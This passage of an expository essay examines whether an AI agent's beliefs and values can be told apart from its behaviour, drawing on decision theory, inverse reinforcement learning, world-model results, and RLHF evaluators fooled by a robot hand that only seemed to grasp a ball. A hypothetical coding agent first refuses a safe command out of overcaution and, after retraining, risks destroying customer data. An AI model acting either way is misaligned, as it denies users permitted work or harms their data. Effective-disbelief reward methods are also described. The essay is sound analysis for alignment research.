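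| Utility, more content | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

On the first description, she would be equally happy to hear that the journal wants a revision or that it has reached a final decision, either acceptance or rejection. Both have a desirability of 0.5. On the second, acceptance is three times as likely as rejection, so the desirability of a final decision rises to 0.75. The desirability of a revision also rises to 0.75, so she remains indifferent between the two. Given the outcome, her beliefs about details that make no difference to her are the same in both descriptions. For example, if the editor could be Alice or Bob, the probability that Alice handled the paper, given that the journal accepted it, doesn't change.

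The example also shows that mixing changes an agent's apparent attitude to risk. On the first description, moving from rejection to revision is worth as much to Eve as moving from revision to acceptance, but on the second, the first move is worth three times as much as the other. In Savage's framework, her choices would determine the relative sizes of these gains within each state.

### Links that a causal theory forbids

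Many philosophers would reject the second description of the traveller because it treats her path as evidence about the world even though the two have no causal connection. Jeffrey's theory has a well-known problem with such evidence. In Broome's version of the twin prisoners' dilemma, you and your twin each choose to act nicely or nastily. You each get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You think so much alike that you will probably choose the same way.

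Jeffrey's formula gives being nice a desirability of about 5 and being nasty about 1. Yet your choice has no effect on your twin's, and you would get more by being nasty whatever she does. Causal decision theory therefore weighs each outcome by the probability of a state that the act doesn't influence. Savage's theory is the leading example. Broome accepts the objection if Jeffrey's theory is meant to guide decisions, but not if it is meant to measure how good it would be for something to be true, since you would be right to be pleased if you learned that you were going to be nice.

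For an agent who follows the causal rule, the mixed descriptions no longer predict the same choices. Suppose the left path is worth 1 in Left World and −0.9 in Right World, while the right path is worth −0.05 in both. If all four cases are equally likely, left is worth 0.05 and right is worth −0.05. After the same mixing as before, Jeffrey's formula still favours left, by about 0.05 to −0.05. But the causal rule uses the overall probabilities of the two worlds, which are now about 0.62 for Left World and 0.38 for Right World, so it values left at −0.21 and right at −0.05. An observer who attributed the mixed probabilities and desirabilities to a causal agent would wrongly predict that she goes right.

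Even in Demski's original example, we could conclude that $c$ is zero if we knew that the traveller considers her path and the world to be independent, because no other value keeps them independent. But we would then already need to know one of her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to Savage's theory, whose axioms are plausible only if the states are independent of the acts. Whoever applies the theory has to know which states the agent considers independent of her acts before using it to infer her beliefs.

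Isaac Levi objected for a different reason, that probabilities for one's own acts have no sensible interpretation. If he is right, the table for the two paths makes no sense, since it gives going left a probability of 0.5 on one description and about 0.56 on the other. Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have replied that such probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often requires them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. They also seem hard to avoid for an agent that predicts its own behaviour.

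### Conditions that make the probability unique

Bolker's theorem makes an exception when desirability has no upper or lower bound, because any value of $c$ other than zero would then make $cV + d$ negative somewhere. In the picture, some arrows come as close as you like to pointing straight up and others to pointing straight down, so sliding them sideways would push some past the vertical and give them negative probabilities.

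It is hard to tell whether an agent meets this condition. Mixing can always turn utilities that are unbounded in only one direction into bounded ones, so they are not a special case. Jeffrey gave an exact criterion for preferences that are unbounded in both directions, but Broome finds it "intuitively opaque" and says it isn't clear what distinguishes these preferences from others that have no best or worst proposition.

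Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, gets a unique probability by adding conditional prospects to Jeffrey's theory, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip will be cancelled". Savage's acts are a special case, since each amounts to a list of what will happen in each state. Suppose a coin is equally likely to land either way, and the traveller doesn't care how it lands. She will find the city if it lands heads and meet the bandits if it lands tails. On her original utilities, this prospect is worth the average of 1 and −1, which is zero, so she is indifferent between it and the certain proposition. On the mixed utilities, it is worth the average of 0.67 and −2, which is −0.67, so she should think it worse than the certain proposition. We could therefore tell which description is wrong from how she ranks the two.

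Bradley's proof allows an outcome's value to vary between states, but it requires a supply of events like the coin toss, which the agent doesn't care about and considers as likely as not. It also requires that for any two prospects, some further condition would make one as desirable as the other. Joyce had objected to a similar assumption in another theory, asking what could possibly make someone indifferent between an asteroid about to destroy all life and a thousand years of peace. Bradley admits that his own assumption is strong, but considers it a technical convenience.

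Bradley doesn't treat these preferences as choices, which is a larger limitation for anyone who hopes to infer beliefs from behaviour. An agent's choices reflect her attitudes to conditional prospects only indirectly. Nobody can offer the traveller a coin toss that decides between the city and the bandits if the world isn't arranged that way, so we would have to ask her what she prefers.

Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, thinks it is a mistake to derive the laws of rational belief from those of rational desire. He gives the agent a ranking of how confident she is in each proposition, alongside her preferences. A coherence axiom requires that if her preferences imply that one proposition is more likely than another, as in the test for equally desirable propositions, her confidence ranking must not imply the opposite. Joyce proves that only one probability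 function then fits, and that the desirabilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem applies to both causal and evidential theories.

Comparisons are enough because two probability functions on Bolker's infinitely divisible propositions are identical if they rank all the propositions in the same order. Mixing therefore always changes the order of some propositions. The traveller considers finding the city and meeting the bandits equally likely, but on the mixed description finding the city is three times as likely. If she can tell us that she considers them equally likely, we can reject that description without knowing her exact probabilities. But we have to trust her answer, as with DeGroot's similar proposal for Savage's framework.

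### Whether the mixed function is a belief

Critics of the vector picture object that calling a function $P$ doesn't make it a belief. Anyone can take a list of preferences, find numbers that reproduce it, write each number as a ratio and call the denominator a probability. Other ratios should then work as well, so the fact that they do is not evidence about whether the agent's beliefs and values are separate. The same caution applies to Savage's theorem, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that an agent's preferences are best explained by taking the theorem's probability and utility functions to be her actual beliefs and desires.

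That kind of argument probably favours the traveller's original description, because the mixed one includes a correlation between path and world that nothing in her situation explains. But this is a judgement about what she is likely to be thinking, and her preferences fit both descriptions equally well.

Demski agrees that the correlation is weird and says it surprised him when he worked out the example. He replies that it follows from Jeffrey's and Bolker's axioms, and that axioms which exclude it, such as Savage's, are cheating. Savage's framework separates states from acts and outcomes before the agent expresses any preferences, so it can't show that her preferences contain that separation. Bolker is also wary of his own axioms, and in his notes for a symposium on Jeffrey's work he describes impartiality as a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles" (Bolker 1998). Without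 that axiom, the preferences need not fit any ratio of two measures.

Demski's reply works against anyone who cites Savage's theorem as proof that preferences reveal a unique set of beliefs. It is much weaker against Joyce, who never claimed this. If the traveller really is as confident of meeting the bandits as of finding the city, the mixed description is false even if it fits her preferences.

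## What could tell a belief from a value

An observer can't work out what the walker, the traveller and April believe from their choices, even though all three choose the option with the highest expected utility. A trained AI system may also reason badly, for example by looking only one step ahead or repeating the same mistake, so a strange choice could come from a false belief, a bad value or faulty reasoning.

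*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) analyses this case. It describes an agent by a reward function $R$, which here stands for what the agent wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a *policy* $\pi$. The policy gives the agent's action in every situation. Biases and false beliefs are part of the planner. The observer knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works, so she can learn nothing more by watching. She has to find a planner and a reward function for which $p(R) = \pi$.

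Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. The program that advises doctors on kidney disease could have the goal of keeping patients healthy, making them ill or helping a chess club win, provided that its reasoning is flawed in a way that still produces the same advice. Guessing the reward function is also risky. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever an assistant does on the agent's behalf, some reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour makes the assistant's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

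### Why simplicity doesn't help

The chess club explanation is absurdly complicated, and it is natural to reply that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They find that three useless pairs are among the simplest that fit:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the kidney program |
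|---|---|---|
| Always produces $\pi$ | Zero for everything | It wants nothing and gives its advice by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ picks, 0 for any other | It wants to give exactly the advice it gives |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ picks, 0 for any other | It hates its own advice and always does what it hates most |

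If a pair fits, applying its planner to its reward produces the policy. This step takes very little code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of the policy and a few extra lines, so they are all close to the minimum complexity.

The pair we would consider correct is probably more complex, though this is only Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture. It has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to define what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational response to Allais's lotteries, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

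Simplicity also fails to exclude the exact opposite of the right answer. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

One account of the kidney program is that its goal is to catch disease and it reasons fairly well. Another is that its goal is to miss disease and its reasoning works against that goal. The second account is about as simple as the first, because its description is only two minus signs longer.

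There are three ways to resist this. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is the shortest. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express things like a minus sign briefly, which seems fair. Another way is to penalise slow programs, since the second planner in the table would have to run the policy once for every available action. But a planner can include a shortcut that recognises this kind of reward and runs the policy only once, and the first pair in the table does no extra computation anyway. The third way is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

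Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what agents want or what counts as reasoning well. She can't deduce these assumptions from observations. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of them.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives a simple case. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Bayesian models of how people interpret each other assign a probability to each explanation and update it on what Ben does. Suppose he picks up the wrong can 5% of the time. If we were 90% sure beforehand that he wanted tuna, the chance that he made a mistake is 32%. If we were 99% sure, it is 84%. The method gives definite answers, but they depend heavily on what the observer assumed about Ben's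 wants and how often he errs.

### Behaviour in other environments

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard name for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Its methods usually assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, and knows how its environment works. Even then, one environment is not enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the known result that behaviour can't distinguish a reward $r$ from

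$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\beta$ is the rate at which it discounts the future, and $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Added up over time, the extra terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no action can change.

Suppose a robot always pulls the left of two levers, which takes it to a charger. It may value being at the charger or pulling the left lever. A suitable $\Phi$ turns one reward into the other. If someone swaps the levers, a robot that values being at the charger will start pulling the right one, while a robot that values pulling the left lever won't change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several recent proofs that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments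 can resolve this ambiguity. The paper is about choosing those environments so that an expert gives as few demonstrations as possible.

But a robot that values the charger and doesn't know about the swap will also keep pulling the left lever. Extra environments separate one value from another only if the agent knows how each environment works, which rules out the false beliefs a developer might want to correct. Extra environments don't help at all with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner that ignores the reward can produce any behaviour in any number of environments.

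### Beliefs from known goals

In planning, an agent uses its goal and a model of its environment to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the policy and the environment to find the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe the remaining combination, using the policy and the goal to find the environment's dynamics, which amounts to recovering a world model from behaviour.

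*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives an earlier result of this kind. It covers decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. The agent has to make good decisions after a wide range of changes to the environment, and it is told which change has occurred. Each change resets or transforms a variable without regard to the others, or does so at random with known probabilities. The observer knows the agent's utility function.

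Suppose the kidney program considers a missed case twice as bad as a needless test, so it recommends testing when the probability of disease exceeds one third. An experimenter replaces a random fraction $\lambda$ of its patients with patients who have the disease, and tells the program the fraction but not who they are. If the program starts to recommend testing when $\lambda$ reaches 0.2, the original probability of disease $p$ must satisfy

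$$0.2 + 0.8\,p = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

An observer who wrongly thought the program treated both errors as equally bad would put one half on the right-hand side and get 0.375, so she would misjudge the program's beliefs because she was wrong about its values.

Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points. For almost all decision tasks of this type, optimal policies determine both the probabilities of the variables that influence utility and the causal relations among them. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

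The inference here depends mostly on already knowing the program's goals, but this kind of experiment could sometimes reveal them too. If the experimenter replaced every patient, making a fraction $\lambda$ ill and the rest well, the program would start to recommend testing at $\lambda = 1/3$, which would show how it weighs the two errors. This is a version of Karni and Schmeidler's lottery with known odds that someone could run on a program. It works only if the program believes the fraction it is given and values outcomes for the substituted patients as it does for the others.

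Richens and colleagues extend the approach to agents whose actions change the world. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. Its rules must stay the same, and the agent must see its state fully. The agent receives goals made up of steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. An observer can then use its policy to estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

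$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition has a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ can handle goals of 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.105. With goals of 501 steps, it is at most about 0.033. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound at 51 steps is 0.021, about twice the probability itself. Even a capable agent can therefore be badly wrong about rare events, which matter a lot for safety.

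The proof relies on either-or goals, which can reveal the probability an agent acts on. Suppose a robot will push a sticking door 100 times and must first choose between two goals: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. If the robot switches from the second goal to the first when $k$ reaches about 30, it acts as if each push has about a 30% chance of opening the door. Meeting either goal counts equally as success, so only the chances should affect its choice. But if the robot likes open doors for their own sake, it will keep choosing the second goal at higher values of $k$, and an observer will overestimate the chance it acts on. Savage's comparison of bets on rain and heads for the same prize has the same weakness.

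Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if it pursues only goals it must achieve with its next action. But their method can work on agents that don't meet their conditions. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the average error in the recovered model was still low and fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

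This is better evidence of knowledge than a fit to Savage's axioms. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random and so needs no knowledge. Their theorem instead requires success in the real environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem beyond fully observed environments.

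However, the theorem is about the true dynamics, and someone who wants to correct a false belief needs to know what the agent believes. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions can't have large false beliefs about common transitions, because it would fail too often. Richens and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which the agent only has to do nearly as well as possible *according to its own model* of the world. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. This version assumes that the agent has such a model and acts consistently with it, so it doesn't cover agents that reason badly. Both versions show that the agent's policy contains the information in the recovered model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

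### When both are unknown

Researchers have tried for some time to interpret behaviour without assuming that an agent's goals or beliefs are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) estimates both together, and *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) infers an agent's beliefs about dynamics from its behaviour. We could also work in stages, first giving the lever robot tasks with goals we know and inferring from its choices what it thinks each lever does. We could then use those beliefs to infer what it wants when left alone. This would distinguish a robot that is unaware of the swap from one that likes the left lever, provided the robot's beliefs stayed the same between stages and it really pursued the goals we set.

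More recent work often doesn't try to identify an agent's beliefs and values completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers both preferences and beliefs, cites a 2022 proof that if environments differ enough, an inferred reward will carry over to new ones even if the observer hasn't fully identified it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's view of what earns reward as part of its world model, which behaviour only partly determines. It then examines which actions remain possible for the agent when conditions change. The results could warn a developer that a system might act dangerously, but wouldn't show whether a belief or a value was responsible. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to all these methods, so any that returns a single answer must assume something about how the agent reasons.

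### New evidence and stated probabilities

Beliefs should respond to evidence in a way that values don't. Suppose an image classifier answers "no" to a blurred picture of a cat. It may be a cat detector that has made a mistake, or a dog detector that is working correctly. If we show it a sharper picture of the same animal, a cat detector will probably change its answer and a dog detector won't. But this test assumes that the mistake came from poor evidence. A cat detector that has learned to treat all hairless cats as dogs will still answer "no" to a hairless cat, however sharp the picture is.

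April and Autumn would also respond differently to evidence if lives saved from malaria count the same for Autumn whether or not alignment research works. Suppose a new result is 100 times as likely if the research will work as if it won't. April's estimate rises from 10% to about 92%, and her expected benefit from 1 billion lives to 9.2 billion. Autumn's estimate rises from 0.001% to about 0.1%, and her expected benefit from 1 billion lives to nearly 100 billion, so she should now be willing to give up far more malaria prevention than April would. But under the state-dependent rewriting described earlier, every life would count 10,000 times as much to Autumn in worlds where the research works, and slightly less than usual in the others. Her choices would then match April's after any evidence.

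Asking for probabilities and scoring the answers seems more direct. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the reported probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who thinks rain has probability $p$ and reports $r$ expects a penalty of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)\,r^2$$

which is smallest when $r = p$. She does best to report what she believes, but only if a penalty point matters equally to her in rain and in dry weather. On the second description of the walker, with rain 20% likely and her utilities tripled in rain and halved in dry weather, her best report is

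$$\frac{0.2 \times 3}{0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

which is exactly what she would report on the first description. The developers of a language model choose how to score its forecasts during training, but that doesn't fix how much the trained model cares about the score. Nor does it guarantee that the model uses the reported number when it makes decisions, though Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggest that the two are at least related in stronger models.

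### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an agent's internal workings could determine which beliefs and values it has when its behaviour fits more than one combination. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he has the tens. Calling is rational in either case, even though the two aims are exact opposites in this hand.

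If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This works only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" represents what its name suggests. If Alice were human, we could instead watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but we would already be relying on many assumptions about what people want.

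A neural network's variables don't have names, so researchers have to work out what its internal states represent, often by altering a state and checking whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular. A network that responds well to all such changes must already have something like a causal world model, so a researcher who assumes that it responds well has assumed most of what she wanted to show. This seems less of a problem if she tests many responses and allows that they may not fit together.

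### What human evaluators believed

The same ambiguity arises when an AI system learns from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and training reinforces what they favour. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour because they thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball.

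Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. In their model, she cares about certain features of behaviour, such as whether the hand grasps the ball, and gives each feature $\omega$ a weight $R(\omega)$. The true worth of a piece of behaviour $\xi$ and her feedback on an observation $o$ are then

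$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R(\omega), \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega)$$

where $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how far the feature is really present and $\varepsilon_\omega(o)$ is how far she believes it is. Suppose she gives a clip a score of 5 because she believes the hand grasped the ball, and she sees no other feature she cares about. Grasping then has a weight of 5, and the actual behaviour, which involved no grasp, is worth nothing. Without a model of her beliefs, training would credit the 5 to holding the hand in front of the ball.

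Even a perfect model of her beliefs may not be enough to identify her values. Suppose she also cares about smooth movement, and in every clip she believes that the hand either grasped the ball and moved smoothly or did neither. Her scores then determine only the sum of the two weights. A score of 5 could be 5 for grasping and 0 for smoothness, or 2 for grasping and 3 for smoothness, so a jerky grasp could be worth 5 or 2. Her score for one clip that she believes shows a jerky grasp would distinguish between them. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believed she saw.

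Lang and Forré make the strong assumption that the observer knows everything about how the evaluator gives feedback except the weights. If the evaluator had noticed the miss and was rewarding a good attempt, it would also be wrong to credit the score to grasping. They concede that nobody has a list of the features people care about. They show that a less exact belief model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows and also meets the condition for removing the ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of large pretrained models, but leave testing to later work.

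### Whether one description is true

Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses whether different pairs of probability and utility that fit all of an agent's choices are rival claims about the agent's mind or different ways of writing the same claim. Constructivists think that probabilities only summarise an agent's preferences, so pairs that fit the same preferences don't really disagree. Realists think that agents have degrees of confidence that help to cause their preferences.

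A realist doesn't have to treat every difference in numbers as a real one. We could multiply all the walker's probabilities by 10, which would be like measuring a table in decimetres instead of metres. Elliott also allows stranger conversions. If we replace each probability $p$ with $10^p$, rain gets about 3.98 and dry weather about 2.51. We then have to raise these numbers to the power of the utilities and multiply, where the usual formula multiplies and adds:

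$$3.98^{5} \times 2.51^{5} \approx 10^5 \quad \text{(take umbrella)}, \qquad 3.98^{0} \times 2.51^{10} \approx 10^4 \quad \text{(leave umbrella)}$$

The exponents are the old expected utilities, 5 and 4. Only the notation has changed.

In expected utility theory, any probability function can go with any utility function. Elliott's test for a mere change of notation therefore requires a translation to convert probabilities by a rule that ignores the utilities, and utilities by a rule that ignores the probabilities. Each rule must also always turn the same number into the same number. The state-dependent rewriting fails this test because taking the umbrella originally has a utility of 5 in both kinds of weather, but the rewritten utilities are 15 in rain and 2.5 in dry weather. A walker who thinks rain is 60% likely therefore has a different psychology from one who thinks it is 20% likely and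 cares more about what happens in rain, even though they always make the same choices.

Elliott doesn't discuss the mixing of probability and desirability in Jeffrey's theory, but this mixing also seems to fail the test, since it makes the traveller's equal probabilities for the city and the bandits unequal. The test is harder to apply to Jeffrey's theory because desirabilities in it already depend on the probabilities.

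Elliott holds that an agent's states of confidence make a description of her true if they exist independently of her preferences and help to cause them. In people, these states are probably patterns of connection between brain cells, which we identify by their normal role in relation to evidence and behaviour. The test shows that the two walkers differ, but we can't use it to identify which one we are watching. We would need to know what causes the walker's choices, for instance whether a weather forecast changes some state in her that then affects many different decisions.

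A constructivist could reply that some agents have no such states, and a realist can agree. The giant table of recorded choices described earlier can behave exactly like an expected utility maximiser, but nothing in it functions as a degree of confidence. So on Elliott's view, no pair of functions would be a true account of what the table believes and wants, even if the pair predicted every entry.

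## Why agents that choose alike can react differently to the same correction

Two agents can make the same choice from every set of options and still behave differently after a developer applies the same correction to both. Suppose agents A and B can each choose between a venture, which pays 9 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and a sure payment of 2. A assigns the venture a 10% chance of success and values every payoff at face value. B assigns it a 90% chance, but values a payoff of $x$ at $x/9$ if the venture succeeds and $9x$ if it fails.

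B's utilities follow the formula for rescaling by state in Savage's framework, so A and B give every option the same expected utility:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Venture | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Sure payment | 2 | 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 18 = 2 |

Both take the sure payment, and they would also agree on any other bet about the venture.

### Replacing one component

Suppose a developer overwrites both agents' utility functions so that every payoff counts at face value, then offers a choice between a venture that pays 10 on success and a sure payment of 4. Before the correction, both agents would have taken the 4. Now A still takes it because A expects only 1 from the venture, while B expects 9 and chooses the venture.

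If the developer instead overwrites both agents' beliefs with a 50% chance of success and offers the original choice, they come apart the other way:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Venture | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Sure payment | 2 | 9.1 |

Now A gambles and B doesn't. Writing 50% into both agents moves their beliefs in opposite directions. To reach 50% by learning, A would need evidence nine times as likely if the venture will succeed as if it will fail, and B would need the reverse.

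Adding to a utility can be safer than overwriting it. If the developer adds 1.5 to the utility of taking the venture whether or not it succeeds, the expected utility rises to 2.4 for both agents, and both take it. If the developer adds the 1.5 only when the venture succeeds, the expected utility is 1.05 for A and 2.25 for B, so only B takes it.

### Teaching with evidence

Suppose the developer instead shows the original agents evidence that favours success by nine to one. A's estimate rises from 10% to 50%, and B's from 90% to about 98.8%. The venture is now worth 4.5 to A and the sure payment 2, while to B the venture is worth 0.99 and the sure payment 0.44, so both agents switch to the venture.

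A and B still agree because Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood of the evidence in that state, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. An agent's choices depend on probability times utility in each state. These products are the same for A and B before the evidence, and the evidence multiplies them by the same numbers. The rescaling differs, but it only multiplies all of B's totals by the same factor, about 0.22 here. The mixed descriptions in Jeffrey's theory also remain equivalent after new evidence. An agent who learns $E$ ranks propositions of the form "$A$ and $E$", which both descriptions already ranked in the same order.

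The change of scale matters if the developer intervenes again. If the developer subtracts 1 from the utility of taking the venture after the evidence arrives, A still takes it, because its total is 3.5 for the venture and 2 for the sure payment. B's total for the venture falls to about −0.01, so B goes back to the sure payment. Before the evidence, the same penalty would have affected both agents equally.

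The guarantee about evidence also requires the agents to agree on all choices, including bets on whatever the evidence is about, but a developer sees only some of those choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a robot moving around a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, for example, it is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right. One robot might get a reward of 1 for landing on any of the squares to the right and −1 for any to the left. Another might get 2 for the two squares diagonally to the right but −1 for the square directly to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both robots get an average reward of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or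 down.

If both robots learn that the floor is no longer slippery, one goes right and the other goes left. They had the same beliefs and opposite values all along, but the difference in values shows in their behaviour once they have a true belief about the floor. They would have disagreed earlier if someone had made them offers that took effect only on a firm floor. Skalse and Abate prove that changing the environment's rules in just one state is enough to make some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour as far apart as two rewards can be under the new rules. This result holds for the standard models of how an agent chooses, provided that the reward may depend on where an action leads.

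Making an agent more patient can have a similar effect. Suppose a robot counts a reward one step later at 90% of its value, and gets an extra 90 for entering a room but loses 100 when it leaves on the next step. When the robot enters, the later loss counts as 90, so the two amounts cancel and it behaves like a robot without either. If a developer raises the 90% to 95%, the loss counts as 95. Visiting the room then lowers the robot's total by 5, and it may start to avoid the room.

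### The founder who needed a probability of 164%

The comparison between A and B explains the puzzle about the startup founder. The founder swapped a 10% chance of $9 billion for a 90% chance of $1 billion, and then seemed to need a probability of 164% after seeing evidence that favoured success by two to one. *Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?*, the comment that raised the puzzle, adds that this number could reach 900%, since certain success would be worth $9 billion.

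The founder changed what the startup would pay but left everything else at its old value. Suppose someone has offered to buy the company for $1.2 billion. Here are the values of keeping and selling it, in billions:

| | Keep, before evidence | Sell, before evidence | Keep, after evidence | Sell, after evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest description | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 1.20 |
| Only the startup's payoff changed | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
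| Every payoff rescaled | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the founder treats all money as B does, dividing it by 9 if the startup succeeds and multiplying it by 9 if it fails. After the evidence, the startup's value hardly rises, but the offer's value falls enough that the founder keeps the company, which is also the honest choice. The impossible probability of 164% appears only if we require the startup's value to rise to 1.64 while the offer's value stays the same.

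This makes the comfortable probability workable in principle but no more attractive, because the founder would have to care 81 times as much about everything that happens if the startup fails, relative to what happens if it succeeds. The comment gives two other reasons for using honest probabilities. Changing one probability in a limited model of the world also changes others, so a founder who is 90% sure of success may expect to need a bigger office. And nobody knows a better way to learn the right combination of probability and utility than to get each one right.

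### Errors that cancel

Trainers can create the founder's problem by accident. For example, a coding agent may sometimes consider running a command that could destroy a customer's data. The true risk is 1%, and losing the data would do 100 units of harm, so the agent should run the command only if the benefit is more than 1 unit. The agent correctly rates the harm at 100 but thinks the risk is 10%. It therefore calculates the expected harm as 10 and refuses to run the command even for a benefit of 5.

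The agent's trainers see that it is overcautious and reward it for running the command until it rates the harm at 10. Its estimate of the expected harm is now 10% of 10, or 1, so it makes the right decision about this command whatever the gain from running it. No one could tell from these decisions that it has a false belief and a bad value.

Later, someone corrects the false belief to 1%. The agent now puts the expected harm at 0.1, a tenth of what it should be, and will risk the customer's data for a gain of 0.5. The correction changed the belief as intended and nothing else, but the agent's behaviour got worse. Someone who checked only the behaviour might decide that the correction had failed and reverse it.

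The bad value can also cause trouble before anyone corrects the belief. If the agent can see that another command has a 50% chance of destroying the data, it will run that command for a gain of 6, although the expected harm is 50. New evidence about the original command can also lead the agent to underestimate the expected harm, though by less. If a warning appears that is ten times as likely when the command is about to destroy the data, the true risk rises to about 9.2% and the expected harm to 9.2, but the agent puts the risk at 53% and the expected harm at 5.3.

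If the agent believes what testers tell it, they could catch the error by telling it the risk and checking how large a gain it requires. It would be better to run this test before training away the caution, because the trainers would see that the agent gives the loss its proper weight and would know to correct its estimate of the risk instead.

### Making an agent act as if an event were impossible

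Designers can also deliberately use values in place of beliefs, or the reverse, since an agent that doesn't care what happens in a state acts as if that state were impossible. *Policy Alignment* (Demski, 2018) gives the example of an agent that values only love, and gives no value to anything in a universe where love isn't real. This agent may appear to ignore evidence that it is in such a universe.

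Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, turn this into a method they call *effective disbelief*. In their simplest example, an agent convinced that a coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent that knows the coin is fair but gets the same fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward. Suppose a bet wins $1 on tails and loses $1,000 on heads. If the agent's reward is always zero on heads, the bet is worth 50 cents to it, so it accepts. But if someone asks for the probability of heads, it can still answer 50%.

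In general, to make an agent with reward $R$ act as if an event $Z$ could not happen, the designer replaces $R$ with

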